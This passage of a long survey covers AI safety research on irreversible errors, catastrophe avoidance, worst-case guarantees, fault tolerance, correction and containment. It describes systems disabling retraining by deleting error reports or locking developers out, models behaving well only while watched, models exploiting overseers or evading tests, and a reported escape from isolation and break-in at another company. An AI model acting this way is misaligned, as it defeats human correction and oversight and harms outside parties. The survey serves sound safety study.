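Christiano replies that if training can't find the best parameters, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. Developers need a bound relative to the best model that training could find. Any satisfactory alignment method must in any case explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. He adds that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted the theory, and that he would change his mind if other experiments did not.

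This is a good reason to expect retraining to reduce ordinary errors, but it does not establish the √T rate. It also relies on an aligned model being about as easy to find as any other, which needs separate evidence. Some results suggest otherwise. For example, Brown and Young's maze agents stayed attracted to their first target, and KataGo repeatedly lost to new circle attacks. But KataGo's attackers trained against frozen copies, which corresponds to a very long retraining delay, and the bound permits large losses when k is large.

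The argument also assumes that developers can calculate U_t exactly, which they often can't, for example when a decision's effects take years to appear. Christiano points out that a low-stakes world can still be dangerous for this reason. If people do not understand what a system is doing, things can get worse through thousands of small steps, none of which looks harmful enough to correct.

### What the bound allows

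If each decision is worth at most one unit (ρ = 1) and retraining takes 100 decisions, then, ignoring constants, the bound allows the following shortfalls.

| Decisions | Allowed shortfall | Share of the total at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |

The bound guarantees nothing until T exceeds k², which is 10,000 here. Faster retraining helps a great deal. If k were 10 instead of 100, the allowed shortfall would fall to 1% after a million decisions instead of a hundred million.

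If one decision can lose a million units while ordinary decisions are still worth one each, ρ is a million. Over a million decisions, the bound then allows a shortfall of 10¹¹ units, which is 100,000 times the value of all the ordinary decisions. The allowed shortfall drops below their total value only after 10¹⁶ decisions, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for any realistic number of decisions.

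A decision that disables retraining can break the bound even if ρ seems small. U_t is calculated as if an aligned model makes all later decisions, so the loss in U_t may be small even when the system deletes its error reports or locks its developers out. But the same flawed system then keeps making decisions without correction, and k rises from 100 to infinity. Christiano therefore requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training quickly or seize resources from people.

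### A few errors can do a lot of harm

Many learning guarantees limit the number of mistakes, but each mistake they count may stand for many bad decisions. Christiano's *Handling adversarial errors* considers a system that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions. On average, it makes 99 unchecked bad decisions before one is checked, so a limit of ten mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions. If developers release a model and stop training it, the number of bad decisions has no limit.

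Later answers can also depend on an earlier error. In Christiano's example, someone asks a system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. Checking this directly would take too long, so the training program works as follows:

1. It asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and about 4,001 to 8,000.
2. It rewards the original answer if the three answers are consistent.
3. It picks one of the two halves at random and checks that answer in the same way.
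4. It continues until the range is a single number, and a person checks whether that number is prime.

Suppose a system wrongly believes that 1 is prime but is right about every other number. Its answers for the full range and for every smaller range that includes 1 are then wrong, but they are consistent with one another, so only a check that ends at the number 1 can reveal the error. That happens once in 8,000 attempts, so this single false belief leads the system to answer wrongly about 8,000 times on average before it receives any correction. Adding more random checks helps only slowly. Christiano concludes that the program must focus on the cases most likely to be surprising, which is also how Uesato and colleagues found the rare falls of their humanoid.

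Errors may also come at the worst possible time. Christiano describes a model that performs well in training only because developers would otherwise discard it, and that might behave differently once the stakes were high. He calls such scenarios outlandish and notes that continued training would still limit how often they could happen. That limit helps only if people can recover from each occurrence.

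### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano proposed a model for decisions that are not low-stakes. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that nobody is willing to let it happen even once. In his model, an agent interacts with its environment in episodes, each of which produces a transcript of observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. The agent fails if any real episode produces a catastrophic transcript.

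An agent's performance has two measures, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. Keeping them separate prevents high reward in ordinary episodes from offsetting a catastrophe, as it can in an average return.

The judge can assess invented transcripts as well as real ones, so the agent can learn about catastrophes without causing any. With unlimited access to the judge, the training program could search before every episode for a situation in which the agent would act catastrophically, train the agent on what it found, and repeat until it found nothing. This process ends if the agent can learn a catastrophe-free policy. But the number of observation sequences to search grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With ten possible observations at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences. Adversarial training is a substitute that needs less computation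 than the full search, but Christiano did not expect it to be enough on its own.

The model assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. Whether this is true depends on how the judge defines a catastrophe. If the judge looked only at outcomes, no policy would be safe, because an environment that could produce any observation could always produce a disaster. Christiano therefore counts a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and should have been able to handle the observations it received. A human judging a powerful system might overlook a harmful action that seems innocent, so Christiano proposes using a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system it judges. Such a team may be as hard to build as a safe agent.

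### Why trial and error cannot find traps safely

Without a judge or any other source of information, an agent can discover an irreversible state only by entering it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a state with a reward of 0, and the agent can never leave either state.

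The agent does not know which action leads to Hell. Suppose it picks action 1 with probability q. If action 1 leads to Hell, the agent's expected regret over T steps is q(T − 1). If action 2 does, its expected regret is (1 − q)(T − 1). Whatever the value of q, one of these is at least (T − 1)/2. The regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and a better learning algorithm can't help because the agent can only find out where an action leads by taking it, and it can't undo that choice.

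Most proofs about learning agents assume away irreversible mistakes. Some assume that the agent returns to the start after each episode, and others that it can get from any state to any other, like the walking robot that could get up after a fall. Plaut and colleagues point out a less obvious method, which is to compare the agent only with what it could still achieve from its present state. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad.

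A person can sometimes undo a mistake that an agent can't. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off a table and can't pick it up without human help. The paper's agent learns to detect and avoid such states, and asks for help if it enters one. In simulated tasks it needed fewer interventions than existing methods. Asking for help afterwards doesn't work when a person can't undo the harm either, as in a fatal crash.

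### Asking before acting

A mentor who shows the agent what to do can warn it about a trap before it enters one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how often an agent would have to ask the mentor for help. If μ_t is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet, the chance of avoiding one throughout is the product of all the μ_t.

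Mistakes that cannot be undone require a stricter goal than the low-stakes bound. Suppose an agent takes T = 10,000 steps, and its risk of such a mistake at each step is 1/√T, or 1%. The average risk per step shrinks as T grows, but the agent's chance of getting through all the steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The total risk has to shrink towards zero, not just the risk per step. A risk of one in a million per step would bring the total down to about 1%.

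Plaut, Zhu and Russell first prove that a mentor alone is not enough. In their example, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, but knowing which one doesn't help the agent in any other section. Suppose that there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent may ask the mentor 1,000 times. It must guess in at least 90% of sections. Each wrong guess causes a catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided one.

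Their positive results therefore need further assumptions. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar states, a condition they call local generalization. If the mentor chose an action in state s′, taking it in state s adds a risk of at most L times the distance between s and s′.

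In the 2025 version, each step works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
3. If that state is farther away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. On a small random share of steps it asks anyway, to keep training the algorithm.

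The learning algorithm limits the number of wrong actions, and the threshold limits the risk of each one to Lε. For a state described by a single number, with L = 1 and a million steps, the method sets ε to 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent takes about 32 wrong actions, each adding a risk of at most 0.1%, so the total added risk is at most about 3.2%.

Plaut and colleagues use this to prove a result for MDPs with traps. A wrong action can send the agent into a worse part of the world for the rest of the run, which costs at most T if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the total added risk by T limits the regret relative to the mentor. With n numbers describing the state, the regret and the number of requests for help are both of order

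$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

Both grow more slowly than T, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks less and less often. They believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with infinitely many states, traps and no resets. Vanessa Kosoy proved a related result in 2019 for finitely many states and hypotheses. In her version, the agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor never takes an unsafe action and sometimes takes the best one.

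The decline in requests is slow when the state has many dimensions. These figures again ignore constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing the state | Share of steps with a request, after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large n. The agent starts with no knowledge and has to ask questions across the whole space of states, so an initial set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. The method also relies on a perfect measure of similarity. If a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray is much more dangerous than a 3 mm one, a measure based on size alone would treat them as nearly the same, so the agent would not ask.

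The guarantee covers every environment that meets the assumptions, but it limits only the expected regret in each one. In the one-number example, an agent could have a 3.2% risk of losing everything and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may learn to be equally reckless.

### Agents that ask too late

Real agents have to judge for themselves when a situation is unfamiliar, which experiments show is difficult. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether such an agent could do better by asking a mentor for help.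 The mentor was a second agent trained with coins in random places.

At first, the agent could ask for help whenever its action probabilities showed uncertainty, for example when even its preferred action had a low probability. Over 1,000 levels, this worked better than never asking. But the agent rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin, and usually asked only after running past it to the right-hand wall.

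An anomaly detector that examined the agent's observations did somewhat better, especially when it used the network's internal representation of the screen, but it only roughly matched an agent that asked for help at random moments. Asking at random clearly beat the methods based on action probabilities. The random requests often came early in the level, while the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

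To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask. Both did far better than all the other methods. The one given the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one given the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent, and had learned to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. Running right had always earned the reward, so representing the coin was unnecessary. A detector that relies on such a network cannot detect a change in something the network does not represent.

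Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple rules did best. One asks when the agent's highest action probability is low, and the other asks with a fixed probability at every step, so the agent is more likely to have asked the longer a level lasts. More elaborate detectors did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Plaut points out that the fixed-probability rule works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, asking afterward would be useless. These experiments therefore test asking for help in a game where the main mistake can still be undone.

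The agents in these tests also had no chance to practise with a mentor before they needed one. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem, with simulated experts and several kinds of environment.

### Caution without a mentor

If no mentor is available, an agent may be able to decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has already learned a policy for familiar situations. For each new input, it can follow that policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information, while following the policy gives at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows how far each input is from familiar ones, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

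Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts on the first input can have infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every option do this. But caution cannot always succeed. Suppose there are T inputs, each at distance T. The policy might earn 1 each time, so an agent that always abstains would forgo T in total. Or the policy might lose LT − 1 each time, so a single attempt would lose about as much. No algorithm does well in both cases.

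Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a certain distance of familiar inputs and stops acting in any region where the evidence shows the policy does harm. The distance is larger for longer runs, because a longer run can absorb a larger loss. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the regret per step shrinks towards zero. Like learning from a mentor, the method becomes impractical when each input is described by many numbers.

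The approach depends on having a safe way to do nothing, such as a chatbot declining to answer. A car can't safely stop in the middle of a motorway. In this model, earlier actions also don't affect the next input, so the model can represent very large losses but not traps, which are states the agent can't escape.

Language-model agents can often quit a task. In a 2025 experiment that Plaut describes, Bonagiri and colleagues ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Telling agents to quit whenever they could not rule out harm raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Only mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The experiment did not test a general reminder to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused these changes. Average scores also do not show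 whether the agents quit before the most damaging actions.

An agent might also learn about irreversible mistakes from near misses, without making the mistakes themselves. A driver who passes within inches of another car does no damage but learns that something dangerous happened. Plaut lists this as future work and says the existing theory does not capture it well. The proofs assume that similar situations have similar outcomes, but a near miss and a crash are almost the same situation with very different outcomes.

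## The argument over which kind of robustness to pursue

Researchers who agree that some mistakes are irreversible still disagree about what to aim for. Some want a guarantee that an AI system will never fail in certain ways. Others expect failures and want to limit the damage, or to correct the system before the damage becomes permanent.

### Guarantees against competent failures

In 2018, Christiano argued that powerful AI systems need a worst-case guarantee, but only against what he called malign failures, in which a system competently pursues a goal nobody intended. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly, perhaps in a way an attacker can exploit. KataGo's misjudgement of circles is benign in this sense. The mouse that runs skilfully to an empty corner is a harmless, small-scale version of a malign failure.

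Christiano thought that eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. Like human incompetence, these failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but they do not systematically favour some other goal over human ones. He thought that malign failures, which do, were less likely and might be possible to rule out.

The distinction is less clear in some designs. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches all possible strategies for the one that best fits the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is only incompetence, but the search will tend to find a strategy that exploits the error. Christiano hoped to make the distinction clearer by training systems to be corrigible (roughly, to help people correct them) instead of training them to find the best strategy. He called this hope highly speculative.

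### Three routes to a guarantee

Christiano's plan, like his 2016 model, relies on a judge, here called the overseer, that is much smarter than the system in training. Developers would build the overseer by amplification, for example by letting a model consult many copies of itself. They would then look for a model that never produces an output the overseer would judge catastrophic.

Adversarial training is one way to pursue worst-case robustness, but it can miss failures no matter how long the search lasts. In Christiano's illustration, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so a year of searching finds 24 failures and a thousand years finds only 34. The real world is far more complex than any training program and can produce others. Christiano suggested letting the adversary read the model's internal workings or even alter some of them. The alterations would need limits, because an adversary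 that could alter everything could make any model fail.

Verification replaces the search with a proof, as the certificates for Atari agents do. It needs a specification, a precise statement of what the model must never do. For a Pong agent, the specification was that no allowed change to the screen alters the chosen action, but nobody can write a comparable definition of catastrophe. Christiano suggested using a trusted model of the overseer as the specification. This model could be slow, because the finished system would not need to run it. Another of his ideas, which needs no written specification, builds on convex relaxation. This technique in effect gives the attacker more options than a real one has, then shows that even this attacker fails. Developers might extend the overseer's judgement to cover these imaginary attacks. He found none of these ideas satisfactory on its own.

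The remaining route is transparency, or examining a model's internal workings to learn why it behaves as it does. Someone who solves mathematics problems only under threat of death would pass every mathematics test, but an observer who could read their thoughts would learn of the threat. Christiano argued that inspection suits malign failures especially well. Gradient training can make part of a network competent only if that part is active during training, so a competent failure must rely on such parts. Inspectors could therefore study the model on its actual training data, without considering every possible input. He also warned that repeatedly training away the failures inspectors understand may leave only failures they do not understand.

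A commenter on Christiano's essay doubted that these methods would provide a guarantee. A well-informed adversary might find every failure, but the developers would have no strong argument that it had. Christiano had already conceded that an adversary would probably miss some failures, and his remedies make the search easier without showing when it is complete. The commenter also regarded the missing specification as a deal-breaker for verification on its own, and expected that a guarantee would require orders of magnitude more queries to the overseer than training does.

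Christiano replied that the overhead of verification depends on the property being verified. It may be small if every model has a close neighbour with the required property while the task itself takes nearly all of the model's capacity. The commenter agreed that overhead was not a clear obstacle, but they did not settle whether avoiding catastrophe is such an easy property. On transparency, the commenter thought Christiano was assuming that AI would not generalise well beyond its training data. He answered that he assumed only that the intelligent parts of a model must do something in training. This supports his advice on where to look, but inspectors might still not understand what they find.

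### When assuming the worst is justified

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris argues that researchers have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. How much the worst case matters depends largely on whether anything is searching for the failure. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the models that training could produce is dangerous and would pass every test. Because training does not search for dangerous models, the chance of getting one is about 0.1%. Now suppose that developers have already built a dangerous model with 1,000 ways to cause harm. Blocking 999 of them achieves very little, because the model can still use the last one.

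The worst-case criterion suits a deployed agent that faces an attacker, or one that may itself be working against its overseers. When nothing is searching for failures, developers need to know how common dangerous models are among those that training could produce. If most of them are dangerous, a bad result is likely even without a search.

Many separately unlikely failures can also justify caution about a deployed agent. If a project can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 0.5%, the chance that at least one happens is 39%. Blocking even far-fetched failures is then worthwhile, but the aim is a low total probability of failure, which is not a worst-case criterion. Shlegeris also mentions the planning fallacy, people's general tendency to be too optimistic. This is a reason to make every forecast somewhat more pessimistic rather than to focus on the worst case.

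Two other reasons concern only how researchers choose their problems. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is seldom true, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. Researchers may also want to work where they can make the most difference. Suppose the chance of success P follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises with progress and falls with the difficulty of the problem. The gain from a little more progress is then proportional to

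$$P\,(1-P)$$

This is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%, so the same work achieves about 25 times as much when success and failure are equally likely. Someone who expects success should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than expected, and someone who expects failure should work on better ones. In either case, the choice of scenario does not show how a deployed agent will behave.

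Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, proposed separating the question of when things will go badly from the question of when to focus on worlds where they do. Christiano's concern with malign failures belongs mainly to the first question, because a competent system with the wrong goal will itself search for situations where things go badly. A benign failure is dangerous in this way only if an attacker searches for it, as attackers did with KataGo.

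One reviewer complained that the post reads like a list and does little more than suggest replies to people who call a scenario far-fetched. The complaint is fair for the single sentence on the planning fallacy, but the replies are still useful because they show that different evidence would settle each dispute. Proof that harmful actions are rare would address a worry about a random process but not one about an adversary.

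### Planning for systems that stay exploitable

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that took part in the attacks on KataGo, expects that powerful systems will probably remain exploitable. Its *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) recommends alignment methods that keep working when parts of them fail.

Most alignment methods use a helper system to train or check the main one. A common helper is a reward model, a network trained to imitate human judgements of the main system's outputs. Training then pushes the main system towards outputs the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. These mistakes are benign, but they can teach a competent main system an unintended goal, which is the failure Christiano feared. Ruling out malign failures may therefore require helpers that have very few benign failures. Christiano's answer would be an overseer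 smarter than the system it judges, but the overseer must also be hard to fool, because training rewards the system for fooling it.

The case for expecting continued weakness rests partly on a "robustness tax", the ability a system loses when developers make it robust. FAR.AI takes most of its evidence for this tax from image classifiers. DensePure, a leading certified defence of 2022, correctly classified 84% of unaltered images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. An ordinary network had reached 84% four years earlier, and the best network had since reached 91%. DensePure could certify 77.8% of images against very small changes, but only 54.6% against changes three times as large, which were still invisible to people. DiffPure, a defence without certificates, lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs of faces from 99.43% to 94%, about a tenfold increase in errors.

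Tsipras and colleagues also proved in 2019 that accuracy and robustness conflict in a simplified problem. But the amount of performance lost in making a system more robust varies and may shrink. FAR.AI acknowledges that some newer training methods reduce this loss and that more capable systems are often more robust. Results from the simulated robots were also mixed.

The paper gives its authors' subjective probabilities for when researchers will solve adversarial robustness. "Transformative AI" here means systems so capable that a large part of the world economy depends on them.

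| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Solved before transformative AI | 20% |
| Solved after transformative AI | 45% |
| Never solved | 35% |

They therefore estimate an 80% chance that transformative AI will be exploitable at first. They think a solution is more likely later because the problem would get far more funding and AI could do some of the research. But the problem might never go away, because progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders.

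These figures are more pessimistic than they look, because "solved" requires only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The problem would still count as solved if an attacker could permanently trick the system into paying 10% too much in a trade, or could temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as the diversion did no lasting harm and the attacker eventually ran out of tricks. The target is therefore only to limit irreversible loss, and the 35% is the probability that researchers never reach even that.

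FAR.AI compares fault tolerance to limiting a computer program's privileges so that a flaw in the program can do less damage. It suggests isolating the main system from any helper it does not need for training, and using several helpers that work in different ways. Developers can also limit how strongly training optimises for a high score, for example by penalising the main system for behaving very differently from a model that imitates people.

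Another suggestion is to build recovery into training by periodically returning the main system to an earlier saved version and retraining it with the current overseer, which has since learned from its mistakes. The overseer would then only have to avoid being exploited in the same way repeatedly. If the retrained system behaves differently from the old one, the old one may have been exploiting the overseer.

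Fault tolerance still requires some robustness. An attack on one network often works on others, so different helpers can fail together. FAR.AI accepts that a small core must still be trustworthy. Securing that core should be easier than securing everything, but the proposal remains a research direction and, according to the paper, needs further work.

### Detecting misalignment and training again

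Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) relies more heavily on correction. Its author, who gives the opinions as his own, compares the plan to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. It concerns early systems with roughly the ability of human experts:

1. Developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, using existing methods.
2. They test it for misalignment in many ways at once, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
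3. If they find a warning sign, they look for its cause.
4. They return to an earlier stage of training, change what seems to have caused the problem and train again.
5. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, then release the model and keep monitoring it. A serious warning after release sends them back to step 3.

Above all, the plan requires developers to notice dangerous misalignment before it causes irreparable harm. They must also identify the cause well enough to remove it, since training away the visible symptom could leave the problem hidden. The process has to end after a reasonable number of rounds, and a model that passes must actually be aligned. Competitors and regulators must leave developers enough time to retrain.

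According to the essay, about six different tests could probably catch any dangerous model at this level of ability, although none would be reliable alone. If each test misses 30% of misaligned models and the misses are independent, only 0.07% of those models get past all six. If 1% of misaligned models share some feature that defeats every test, about 1.1% get past, roughly 15 times as many. Keeping the tests independent therefore matters more than adding a seventh.

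Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. Suppose every aligned model passes the tests, as do 1% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 1% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in 100 does, about 50% are. Ten failed attempts in a row would be very unlikely in the first case and likely in the second, so a model that passes after many failures deserves much less trust. The changes made after each failure may also favour models that evade the tests. The Anthropic essay acknowledges this selection pressure but says it is plausible that excellent tests could survive thousands of rounds.

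The essay's main evidence is that thorough testing could have caught essentially all the natural cases of misalignment known when it was published, though that record cannot include cases nobody detected. The essay also predicts that the plan will become less reliable once systems are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, and it largely gives up on highly confident arguments that a system is safe.

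### Containment and correction at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a cycle of this kind. An internal model that could work on its own for long periods took unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that judges whole sequences of actions. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they still missed to be low in severity. The correction worked partly because only a limited group had been using the model, under monitoring.

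A more serious failure followed in July, when OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out measures that combine limits on harm with correction. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes these measures in detail. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff begin to use a model in their ordinary work, it gains access to the internet and the company's code, and alignment becomes more important. A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each new stage.

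OpenAI also wants a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, before it continues any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, so for now a safety case is more an organised judgement about risk than a certification of safety.

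Correction can prevent irreversible harm only if it is fast enough:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This shortens only the last delay on the left. On September 20, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours.

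OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, had already set an expectation that teams would pause work if nobody cleared an alert within 30 minutes. If that covered the September job, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically, without waiting for a human decision, when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. Detection could still take 15 minutes, and stopping the job cannot retrieve what the model has already sent. Isolation helps with both problems because a model then needs more time to do serious harm and can do less of it.

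These measures take substantial computation and time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the monitored models. After the September incident, it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

### Comparing the targets

| Target | What developers can measure | Main cost | What they must specify | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
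| Guarantee against malign failures | Failures found, or a completed proof | Search, verification and perhaps lost ability | What counts as a catastrophe | Better tests and tools, but no guarantee |
| Fault-tolerant alignment | How often different helpers fail together | Extra helpers and less forceful training | Which parts an attacker or the main system can reach | Limits on damage, if the core holds |
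| Repeated correction | How many deliberately misaligned models the tests catch | Testing and repeated training | Which signs count as misalignment | Evidence that alignment is hard, if harm is still reversible |
| Containment with a fast halt | Escapes, detection times and halting times | Monitoring, pauses and restricted access | Which routes lead out of isolation | Time to respond, unless the harm is already done |

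The easiest measurements to make are the least useful for judging whether a system is safe. OpenAI can time a halt to the second, but a fast halt is useless if a harmful action looks ordinary and nobody orders one. The Anthropic essay proposes a more demanding test, in which researchers who know every safeguard build a misaligned model designed to get past them all. Success would show that the safeguards are inadequate, but failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because many other misaligned models are possible. FAR.AI suggests measuring whether robustness improves as quickly as ability when systems grow, which would show whether the gap between the two is closing but not whether any one system is safe.

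A guarantee offers the most protection if researchers can obtain it, but it protects nobody until the proof is finished, and even then it covers only the catastrophes in its specification. Containment does not require a definition of the model's goals, so it can limit the harm from both benign and malign failures, but its protection weakens as the model gains the access that makes it useful. Researchers can pursue both, using containment to reduce the harm from a failure while they continue to work on guarantees.

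The case for repeated correction depends on what developers do when corrections fail. If the same warning signs keep returning, the Anthropic essay calls for developers to change plans and explain why alignment does not seem tractable. FAR.AI expects companies to be reluctant to abandon a very expensive system over one failed check, and more likely to adjust its training and try again, which gives the system another chance to pass by exploiting the test.
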